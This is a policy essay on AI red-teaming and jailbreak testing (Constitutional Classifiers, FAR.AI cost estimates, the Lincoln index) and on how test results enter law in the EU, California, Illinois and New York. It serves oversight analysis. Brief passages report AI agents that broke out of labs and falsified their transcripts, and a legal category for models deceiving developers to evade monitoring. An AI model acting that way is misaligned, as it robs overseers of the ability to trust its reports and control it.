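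President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. In June 2026 he signed a new order under which the government will ask companies for up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. CIO Dive reports that participation is voluntary. In May, NIST's testing center had announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, but the agency later removed the announcement without explanation. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that NIST now advises developers to red-team continuously and keep updating defenses rather than aim for perfect prevention. This is a more modest view of what testing can achieve than the White House took in 2023.

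### The critique by Feffer and colleagues

The first systematic critique of the practice came from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises they found through public reports and news stories: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus the DEF CON contest. They also classified 104 research papers and read the public comments NIST had received on the executive order.

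The red teaming exercises studied had no agreed purpose. One looked for specific risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behavior in general. Some organizations tested once, and others used each round to choose the targets of the next. Narrow instructions steered testers away from other harms, but broad instructions did not reliably produce a broad search, because testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to provoke.

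The six exercises used three kinds of team, and each tended to miss different things.

| Team | Time and resources | Access | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers or visitors to an event | About 30 to 50 minutes per task | The model as outside software can reach it | Harms that take longer to provoke |
| Chosen experts | Few limits; some exercises lasted six or seven months | Usually the same, sometimes a version without safety guardrails | Harms outside the specialties selected |
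| Other language models | Limited by computing power and number of prompts | Usually the full model | Harms missing from the data used to train the automatic grader |

The 104 research papers were just as varied. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. They conclude that researchers put too much effort into the disputed kind. This is one of their weaker points, because their disputed category includes instructions for building a bomb, which many officials would rank among the most serious harms.

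The findings on reporting are more troubling. Only three of the six red-teaming exercises led to published examples of the harmful behavior, and only one led to a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. None disclosed its complete cost. All six found problems, but it was often impossible to tell whether anyone had fixed them. Vulnerabilities that outside researchers reported to developers mostly persisted.

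None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest this is because an internal team may have a conflict of interest that keeps it from recommending against release, while an external team usually lacks the power to block it. The finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could only study public exercises, and a company that quietly dropped a model after a bad result would have little reason to announce it.

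Feffer and colleagues write that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. If nobody specifies the scope of a test, what the company must report or what happens after a failure, the company can cite the test as an assurance whatever it found. They do credit the testing with revealing, in every exercise they reviewed, harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they accept that companies may do better work than they publish.

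Their remedy is a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version the team tested, whether the team's resources matched those of a real adversary, and who is responsible for the fixes.

### What has changed since

Feffer and colleagues' complaint about missing standards still held a year later. CSET (2025) reports that participants in a December 2024 workshop acknowledged that there were no best practices for red teaming. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) go further and argue that testing cannot deliver the guarantees policymakers want. Testers can only sample a system's possible behavior, so they have to assume how the untested errors are distributed to infer overall reliability. Spelda and Stritecky think safety claims became acceptable because companies visibly performed security routines, not because the tools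 could support the claims. They are right about guarantees, but tests can still provide good evidence about common failures, as Kaur's calculations show for benchmarks.

Some exercises have become more rigorous. At DEF CON 2024, contestants had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output, whereas a single bad output had been enough the year before. Organizers have also recruited more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes a NIST pilot that enrolled 457 US residents and a Singaporean exercise on bias across nine countries and languages. The paper argues that in-house teams are often too uniform and favor the developer's own list of harms. The pilot's tasks included harmful dietary advice and film spoilers, so it was more a test of the method than of any grave danger.

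The largest change is in the models' defenses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as of the other. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The gains are also concentrated in a few areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the same model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A red team would therefore have reported that model as fairly strong or weak depending on whether it was assigned to biology or to something else.

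As models become harder to break into, the effort a break-in takes is more informative than whether one occurred. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports this effort as a dollar cost. It attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak (a method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests) below an estimated $14,000.

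AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that got the model to help with cyberattacks. This report and FAR.AI's can both be true, because the attacker may have spent more than $14,000 or tried something FAR.AI had not. If FAR.AI had simply called the model secure, the jailbreak would have proved that claim wrong.

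### Estimating what the testers missed

A red team normally reports only the flaws it found, but two teams that search separately can also estimate how many flaws they both missed. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how software developers can do this with a formula called the Lincoln index. One team searches the code for flaws, and a second team searches the same code before anyone fixes them.

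Suppose one team finds 40 failures in an AI system and a second team finds 50, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's failures. If it also found a quarter of all failures, its 50 are a quarter of the total, which is therefore 200. In general, the estimate is ab/m, where a and b are the numbers of failures each team found and m is the number both found. The teams have found 80 different failures, so about 120 remain unfound.

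The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. If the true total is 200, the overlap will usually fall between about 5 and 15 by chance, which gives estimates from 400 down to 133.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the second team is as likely to find a failure that the first team missed as one that the first team found. This is false when the teams search in similar ways. Suppose the system has 200 failures that appear in English and another 300 that appear only in other languages, and both teams test only in English. They could get the same results as before, 40, 50 and 10, and would again estimate a total of 200. The true total is 500, and 420 failures remain unfound instead of 120. The same bias arises to a lesser degree whenever two teams have similar training or use the same software, because both find the easy failures, which makes the shared number m too high and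 the estimate too low.

Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error, because few of their findings overlap and the estimate comes out too high. But AI red teams that draw on the same published methods probably search in similar ways, so it is safer to treat the estimate of 120 as a minimum.

With language models, it is also hard to decide when two prompts reveal the same failure. If judges count every wording separately, the two teams' findings will barely overlap and the estimate will be enormous. The method also requires the developer to leave the system unchanged between the two searches. An attacker may need only one of the remaining failures, and the estimate doesn't measure how serious they are.

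### A clean result and the test that followed

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) provides an unusually well-documented case of a clean result followed by a failure. The company built filters to stop its model Claude from giving out dangerous knowledge and announced that a prototype was "robust to thousands of hours of human red teaming for universal jailbreaks". The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built an updated version and invited the public to attack it for a week in February 2025.

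| | Prototype | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Period | Two months | One week |
| Forbidden questions to get answered | 10 | 8 |
| Testers or teams that got every answer with one universal jailbreak | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case |

The second result doesn't refute the first, because the two tests used different systems and different questions. The public test was also easier in some respects than a real attack. An automatic grader told testers at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the week, although it would try to in normal use.

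Still, finding no universal jailbreak was weaker evidence than "thousands of hours" suggests. If each of the 3,000 hours were an independent trial, the rule of three would put the upper bound at one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The public test produced one in 3,700 hours, well within that bound. If the prototype had been as breakable as the updated version, testers would still have found no universal jailbreak about 44% of the time, so the prototype may have been no stronger.

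Testers learn as they go, so hours of testing are not really independent. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days (two of them by methods that Anthropic did not count as universal). If Anthropic had ended the test after five days, it could have reported a second clean result.

Anthropic's claim about the prototype passes the claim test because the company gave the hours, the number of testers and the definition of success. It also warned that the filters might not stop every universal jailbreak, and published the failures three days after the public test ended. Its statement that the updated version had "a similar level of robustness" had weaker support. At the time, Anthropic cited only automated tests of the new version, in which 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters.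 Machine-written attacks don't adapt to the system as a determined person does.

### The case for red teaming

Defenders of red teaming can accept almost all of this criticism. A reproducible failure is real even if the team searched badly, and the developer can fix it. CybersecAsia reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours of testing, and that OpenAI added further detection systems to GPT-5.6. Breaking the best-defended models now takes far more work than it used to. Developers probably couldn't have achieved that without people attacking earlier models, although no study seems to have isolated red teaming's contribution.

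On this view, the problem arises when someone reports a red-teaming exercise as a pass. CSET describes red teaming as an indicator that people often treat as a guarantee, and recommends reading a result as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. It had warned regulators after the 2023 contest that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe and secure.

The defense is largely right, but it leaves out the choice of what to test for. Developers fix the failures they ask their red teams to find, which probably helps explain the gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes in FAR.AI's example. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behavior and whose interests the testing protects. A company could report every result honestly and still never test for a harm that matters mainly to people outside it.

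Officials can also read too much into a failure. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak. According to CybersecAsia, the US Commerce Department responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. AI Frontiers describes what seems to be the same finding as an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". If the department had no other evidence, its decision fails the sole-basis test. Expert testers find vulnerabilities in every system they examine, so finding one is weak evidence that this model was more dangerous than those that stayed on sale. Anthropic later restored the model with a new filter that it says blocks this exploit more than 99% of the time, a figure that doesn't cover other exploits.

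## How test results are written into law

The Commerce Department's response to the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak applied to one model and proved temporary. A statute sets in advance what follows from a given kind of test result, including for models not yet built. The officials who apply it years later may never read the caveats in the original research. Legislators have written test results into law in five main forms, often using several in one law.

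| Legal form | Example | What the regulator learns | What is easily forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trigger | Computing thresholds in the EU and California | Training the model took a lot of computing | Smaller models can be dangerous too |
| Duty to test | EU AI Act, Article 55 | What the company's tests found | How hard the testers tried |
| Duty to follow one's own framework | California, New York, Illinois | What the company promised to do | The company chose the promise |
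| Required audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Whether an outsider thinks the company kept its promise | Keeping the promise may not make the model safe |
| Presumption of compliance, or safe harbor | EU harmonized standards | The company followed a named document | The document may not fit the newest systems |

### Computing thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and those capabilities bring extra duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

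A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

A company can calculate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at elicitation. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes just over 10^26 operations to train today could be matched next year by an equally capable one trained with about 3.3 × 10^25, which California's law would not cover. Soon after the second year, a model with the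 same capability would also fall below the EU threshold.

The EU has two ways to correct for this. A company can argue that its model lacks the abilities inferred from the number, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. SB 53's correction process is slower. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027 and annually after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

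Neither law treats a model below the threshold as safe. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. It is reasonable to rely on a crude number to decide which companies deserve attention. SB 53 also limits its heavier duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford the paperwork, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

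### Duties to test and to keep promises

Article 55 requires companies to evaluate models above the EU threshold, including by adversarial testing. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025 and separate from the labeling Code, gives the details. Companies that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model and elicit its capabilities as well as realistic misusers could. They must normally update the report every six months for their most capable models. The regulator therefore gets some evidence of how hard the testers tried, which a duty to test alone would not provide.

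Australia considered a broader duty in September 2024, when its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, one of which required testing before release and monitoring afterward. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", but doesn't prescribe any particular test. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, assesses its models against them and uses outside assessors. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far third parties were involved. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as built on the same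 template as SB 53.

Under these laws, the public gets a summary of tests that the company chose, judged against thresholds that the company also chose. The value of this disclosure depends on what the companies' frameworks commit them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as large as pausing development, and several measured the company's risk relative to its competitors, which would let standards fall across the whole industry.

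The criteria were demanding for such a young field, and the scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised far more than they did.

Frameworks do sometimes constrain developers. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune. It is unclear whether SB 53 influenced the pause, because OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face break-in.

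The law may also weaken the commitments it enforces. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because a vague commitment is nearly impossible to break, a cautious lawyer will prefer it to a precise one. A company can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine is probably too small to change much, since even for the smallest company with these duties it comes to at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation.

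### The incident California's law missed

Incident reports are supposed to make up for the limits of testing by showing what happened when a test's assumptions failed. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Hugging Face break-in was the first big trial of this rule. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a senior official from the office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

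Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how that could be. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the first two conditions, but that the last would be hard to meet.

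They wrote in July, before outside investigators found that some agents had falsified their transcripts. That finding makes it much easier to argue that there was deception. The condition about catastrophic risk is still open to dispute, and the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. The office's reading of the statute is defensible, which suggests that the problem is in how the law was drafted. A developer would have to establish deception and increased risk before it knew whether it had to report, but the main purpose of a report is to help others work out whether there was deception or increased risk.

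The state and the public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, and that OpenAI now wants a stricter version. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

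A more favorable account comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own risk management for now and gives government bodies some power to check their claims. The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they also write that California needs stronger arrangements for assessing models and has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. More than a year after the law passed, they still list which companies it should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be among the open choices. (Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the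 Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but not all from a distance.)

If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, its failure to capture the most informative incident of the year is serious. California does better on the known-limits test. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to draft improvements, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set them out on November 18. They include baseline standards written by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations.

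### Audits and presumptions

Illinois went further than California by requiring audits. Latham & Watkins call SB 315 the first American law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. From January 1, 2028, these developers must hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance" with the part of the law that deals with frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026).

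The auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework. A company could do everything its framework required and still have a dangerous model, because the framework required little. If a framework says that the company "may consider" outside testing, a company that briefly considers it has complied. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary written by lawyers for lawyers soon after the law was signed, introduces the duty as "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models", without this main qualification. Journalists and legislators will probably leave it out too.

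An audit of this kind is still worth having because it would answer Bauer-Kahan's question, which nobody in California can answer now. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns.

California has since taken a voluntary approach with SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law creates state-approved bodies that can assess AI systems. Moses (2026) reports in a forum post, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, that no developer has to use them, and that an assessment is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company. If courts apply that wording as written, it is worth copying, because a company gets some credit for being assessed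 and a person harmed by its AI system can still show that the assessment missed the problem.

A document has more legal force when following it creates a presumption of compliance. In the EU, only a harmonized standard does this, as with the labeling rules. Companies can rely on the Code for general-purpose models to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists, but following the Code does not create the presumption. SB 53 has a limited version of the presumption. California can designate a federal rule on incident reporting, and a company that follows that rule then counts as complying with the state's own. The state must first find the federal rule at least substantially equivalent, and must withdraw the designation if that stops being true.

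A separate bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website, which uses different terms from SB 315, takes a looser approach. A developer with a similar safety protocol would satisfy one of the bill's duties if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This would spare companies duplicate work. But if European officials later weakened their code, the Illinois duty would also weaken, even though Illinois legislators hadn't voted on the change. American financial rules used to depend on credit ratings in a similar way.

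### New York City's bias audits

The effects of SB 315's audits will not be known for years, but New York City already requires audits of a different kind of AI. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

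The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

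In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested how the duty worked. They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. The duty applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and in practice each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

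Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this pattern, but they had no way to see unpublished audits. For example, suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and 40 get ratios below 0.8. If those 40 decide that the law doesn't cover their tools because a recruiter makes the final decision, the public will see only the 60 good audits.

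In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, three-quarters went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same companies. Some of these may turn out to be lawful, but the gap is too large to be only a matter of interpretation. Complaints were also a poor basis for enforcement because applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect a violation.

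SB 315 avoids part of this problem. Its computing and revenue thresholds leave a company much less room to decide that it isn't covered, and there are few enough frontier developers for officials to know them all. Illinois is worse off in another respect, because its auditors will check each company against a text that the company wrote, whereas New York City defined exactly what the auditor had to calculate.

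### The borrowed authority of evaluations

Officials don't notice that many of these tests have little agreement behind them. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) offer one explanation in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They argue that companies and governments describe AI evaluations in the language of formal standards, which gives the evaluations an authority they haven't earned.

A formal standard, as bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) use the term, is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process. Experts write it under rules about who takes part and how the group handles objections. In most industries, people agree on a standard before testing products against it. In AI, a company or research group publishes a test, others start reporting scores on it, and officials come to treat it as if somebody had agreed that it measured the right thing. Abdu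 and Jacobs call this substitution the "standards metaphor". One of their examples is the US Commerce Department's decision in June 2025 to turn its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations central to its work.

Evaluations can seem to have three qualities that people associate with standards. Standards seem neutral, so a benchmark score seems neutral too, although someone chose which harms it covers. Standards come from experts in the relevant field, but the people who write a test of child safety or election misinformation may be experts only in AI. Standards are supposed to work for everybody, while an evaluation may work much worse for some languages or groups. Since there is little agreement on which test suits which purpose, companies can also pick the ones that make them look good.

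Abdu and Jacobs note that large firms have promoted complicated standards to keep out competitors, and that since about the 1980s small groups of companies have written standards without wide consultation. They also don't expect that making evaluations more like standards would settle disputes that are really political. They advise agreeing on meaningful standards before designing the evaluations, with the public interest represented in both.

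The essay is persuasive about the language but gives less evidence of its effects. It mostly quotes companies and agencies, and it doesn't trace a case in which legislators gave a test more weight because someone had called it a standard. Abdu and Jacobs also read Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an argument for delaying regulation. Amodei told a subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for money to improve it. His testimony may have served as an argument for delay, but it was also a fair warning against trusting the tests of the time.

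There is a serious case for legislating before standards exist. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior, a law should start by collecting the information needed to write them. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Both organizations are generally wary of regulation, so their support for even these limited requirements is notable. Waiting for standards can also delay regulation. The European standards bodies fell behind schedule on standards for the EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, partly because the standards were not ready.

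Abdu and Jacobs's argument applies much more strongly to a presumption of compliance than to a duty to publish test results. A duty to publish needs no consensus about the tests, because readers can still discount a poor one. Under a presumption of compliance, the regulator must stop discounting. SB 53 mostly relies on disclosure. It requires companies to describe how they incorporate standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't certify any test. Legislators can reasonably require disclosure now and hold back presumptions until there is a standard that deserves one.

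New York City's experience suggests that agreement on a measure isn't enough. The impact ratio is simple and has been used in employment law for decades, and the city's rules defined it precisely. The city's law still produced very little evidence, because employers could decide that they weren't covered and hardly anyone checked.

### Drafting choices and their costs

Legislators can write a law so that the limits of a result stay attached to it. Each way of doing so costs something.

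| Provision | Wording that keeps the limits | Wording that drops them | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The report names the version, tools and safeguards tested, and the harms left out | The company states that it assessed the model | Gaps in testing may interest attackers |
| Expiry | A result lapses after a fixed time | A result stands until somebody challenges it | Repeated tests of systems that haven't changed |
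| Retesting | New training, tools or safeguards require a new test | Only a new model requires one | Slower updates, and disputes about which changes count |
| Incidents | Near misses are reportable | Only injury or enormous loss is reportable | More reports, many of them trivial, and staff to read them |
| Other evidence | Officials can investigate or intervene despite a good result | A good result settles the matter | Less certainty for companies, and some mistaken interventions |

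Existing laws mix the two kinds of wording. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework, but the test results never expire. It requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves each company to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. Given what happened in New York City, that discretion deserves more attention than it has received. The EU Code's six-month updates are stricter and take more work, although the Code spares companies that work in some cases, such as when the model hasn't changed.

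Stating the scope of a test is probably the easiest improvement, since testers already know what they tested. Doing so does create a security risk, but a manageable one. SB 53 already lets companies redact information to protect security and trade secrets, and requires them to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

Wider incident reporting would have made the most difference in 2026. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers should report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or that expose a security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and a full account after it has dealt with the emergency, and report less urgent matters periodically. They also warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments turn up, and no law sets a minimum for those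 assessments, it can reduce its reporting by looking less carefully. Any duty to disclose test results therefore needs some minimum duty to test, which SB 53 lacks.

The hardest choice is how much power to give the government to act on evidence other than test results. The Governor of California's recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would give the government less power. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential text in Congress before Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would need no license. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Congress has not adopted the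 draft.

Anthropic has an obvious interest here because the Commerce Department's controls had shut down its model, but that episode also gives its position some support. An official acting without court review can overreact to a single jailbreak, while a court would at least ask what other evidence there was. But requiring proof of imminent danger is a problem, because evaluations usually show only that a model has a worrying ability or that testers couldn't rule one out. By the time anyone could prove imminent danger to a judge, it might be too late to prevent the harm. A law could instead allow a short halt on incomplete evidence and require officials to justify it in court within days. Companies would still lose money to some unnecessary halts, but each would be brief, and officials would have to explain in public how much weight they had put on the test.

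## Why decision makers overrate technical results

Ministers rarely read the test report before deciding how much weight to give a safety test. They have probably read a briefing that an adviser based on somebody else's summary. Each writer has to leave something out, and the conditions attached to a result are easier to omit than the result itself.

### How caveats get lost

James March and Herbert Simon coined the term "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations* for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person can't check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust the sender. March and Simon considered this normal, since a large organization could not operate if everyone went back to the raw data. But it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the first summary. The book mostly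 collects propositions from earlier research, many of them untested, so it describes the mechanism but doesn't show how often it leads to bad decisions.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference between two systems in the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. They took 10 minutes on one system, using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than 7 hours and a new method on the other. The result is a good example of the mechanism because its wording changed as it spread.

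| Document | Wording about the safeguards | Limits lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Body of the report | Two systems, tested on biological misuse, "one of the most heavily defended domains" | None |
| Executive summary | A "40x difference" between two models, for "certain malicious request categories" | The test covered only biological misuse |
| Government press release | From minutes to hours "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement" | The figure compares two systems, on some kinds of request |
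| The institute's review of its year | "improving safeguards" | The remaining vulnerabilities |

The press release is the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and the last row comes from UK AISI. The most misleading phrase is "between model generations". It suggests that each new model is much harder to break than the one before, but the researchers compared only one pair of systems. In separate data, they found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (capability explained about 10% of the variation in resistance). They concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. A reader of the press release would expect the next model to be safer, but the research gives little reason to expect that.

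The press release kept other important caveats, including that every system tested remains vulnerable and that protection varies between companies. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a short summary by a trade association, also kept the point that protection varies between kinds of misuse, which shows that a brief summary can include this limit.

Two other changes are harder to explain by lack of space. The researchers had written that there was no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves or to underperform on tests. The press release made the much broader claim that "No models in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". It also changed cyber tasks that typically require "over 10 years" of human experience to a task requiring "up to 10 years". That change makes the models look less capable, so some of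 these errors are probably careless copying.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises an authoritative picture of what leading systems "can and cannot currently do". The researchers had warned that they may underestimate the most that models can do, so claims about what models cannot do may be wrong. Both official documents fail the claim test. The failure is mild because no known decision relied on the 40-fold figure, although the factsheet says the report will inform policy.

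Ministers may cite safety testing without mentioning its results. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, and that this access served "to identify risks in advance", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement offers reassurance because someone ran tests, regardless of what they found. Ministers don't present testing as the government's only protection, though. In another exchange reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan listed the institute, a wider industry of AI auditors, and regulation at the point of use.

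Officials can also drop a caveat the first time they announce a result. In September 2025 the US government's testing center compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a common jailbreaking technique got DeepSeek's most secure model to respond to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On the same page, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only one foreign company and, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out, did not include its newest model, V3.2.

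In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), a congressman said he hoped the evaluation would build support for banning DeepSeek on government devices. The security findings are a fair argument for a ban, but the cost finding was out of date by 2026. The center had reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 NIST found DeepSeek's V4 more cost-efficient than the cheapest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In June 2026, US senator Budd (2026) still cited the 2025 news page in a letter about the government's capacity to evaluate AI.

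Lutnick's statement appears directly above the findings, so a long chain of summaries can't explain it. Either he misread the findings or he had reasons to go beyond them.

### Confidence at a distance

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that doubt about a technology depends on people's relationship to it. In the 1980s he interviewed people involved with the guidance of American nuclear missiles for his book *Inventing Accuracy*. Engineers who worked on the guidance systems knew many ways an accuracy figure could be wrong. People who relied on the figures without producing them tended to be confident. Doubt was high again among people alienated from the missile program or committed to a rival such as bombers.

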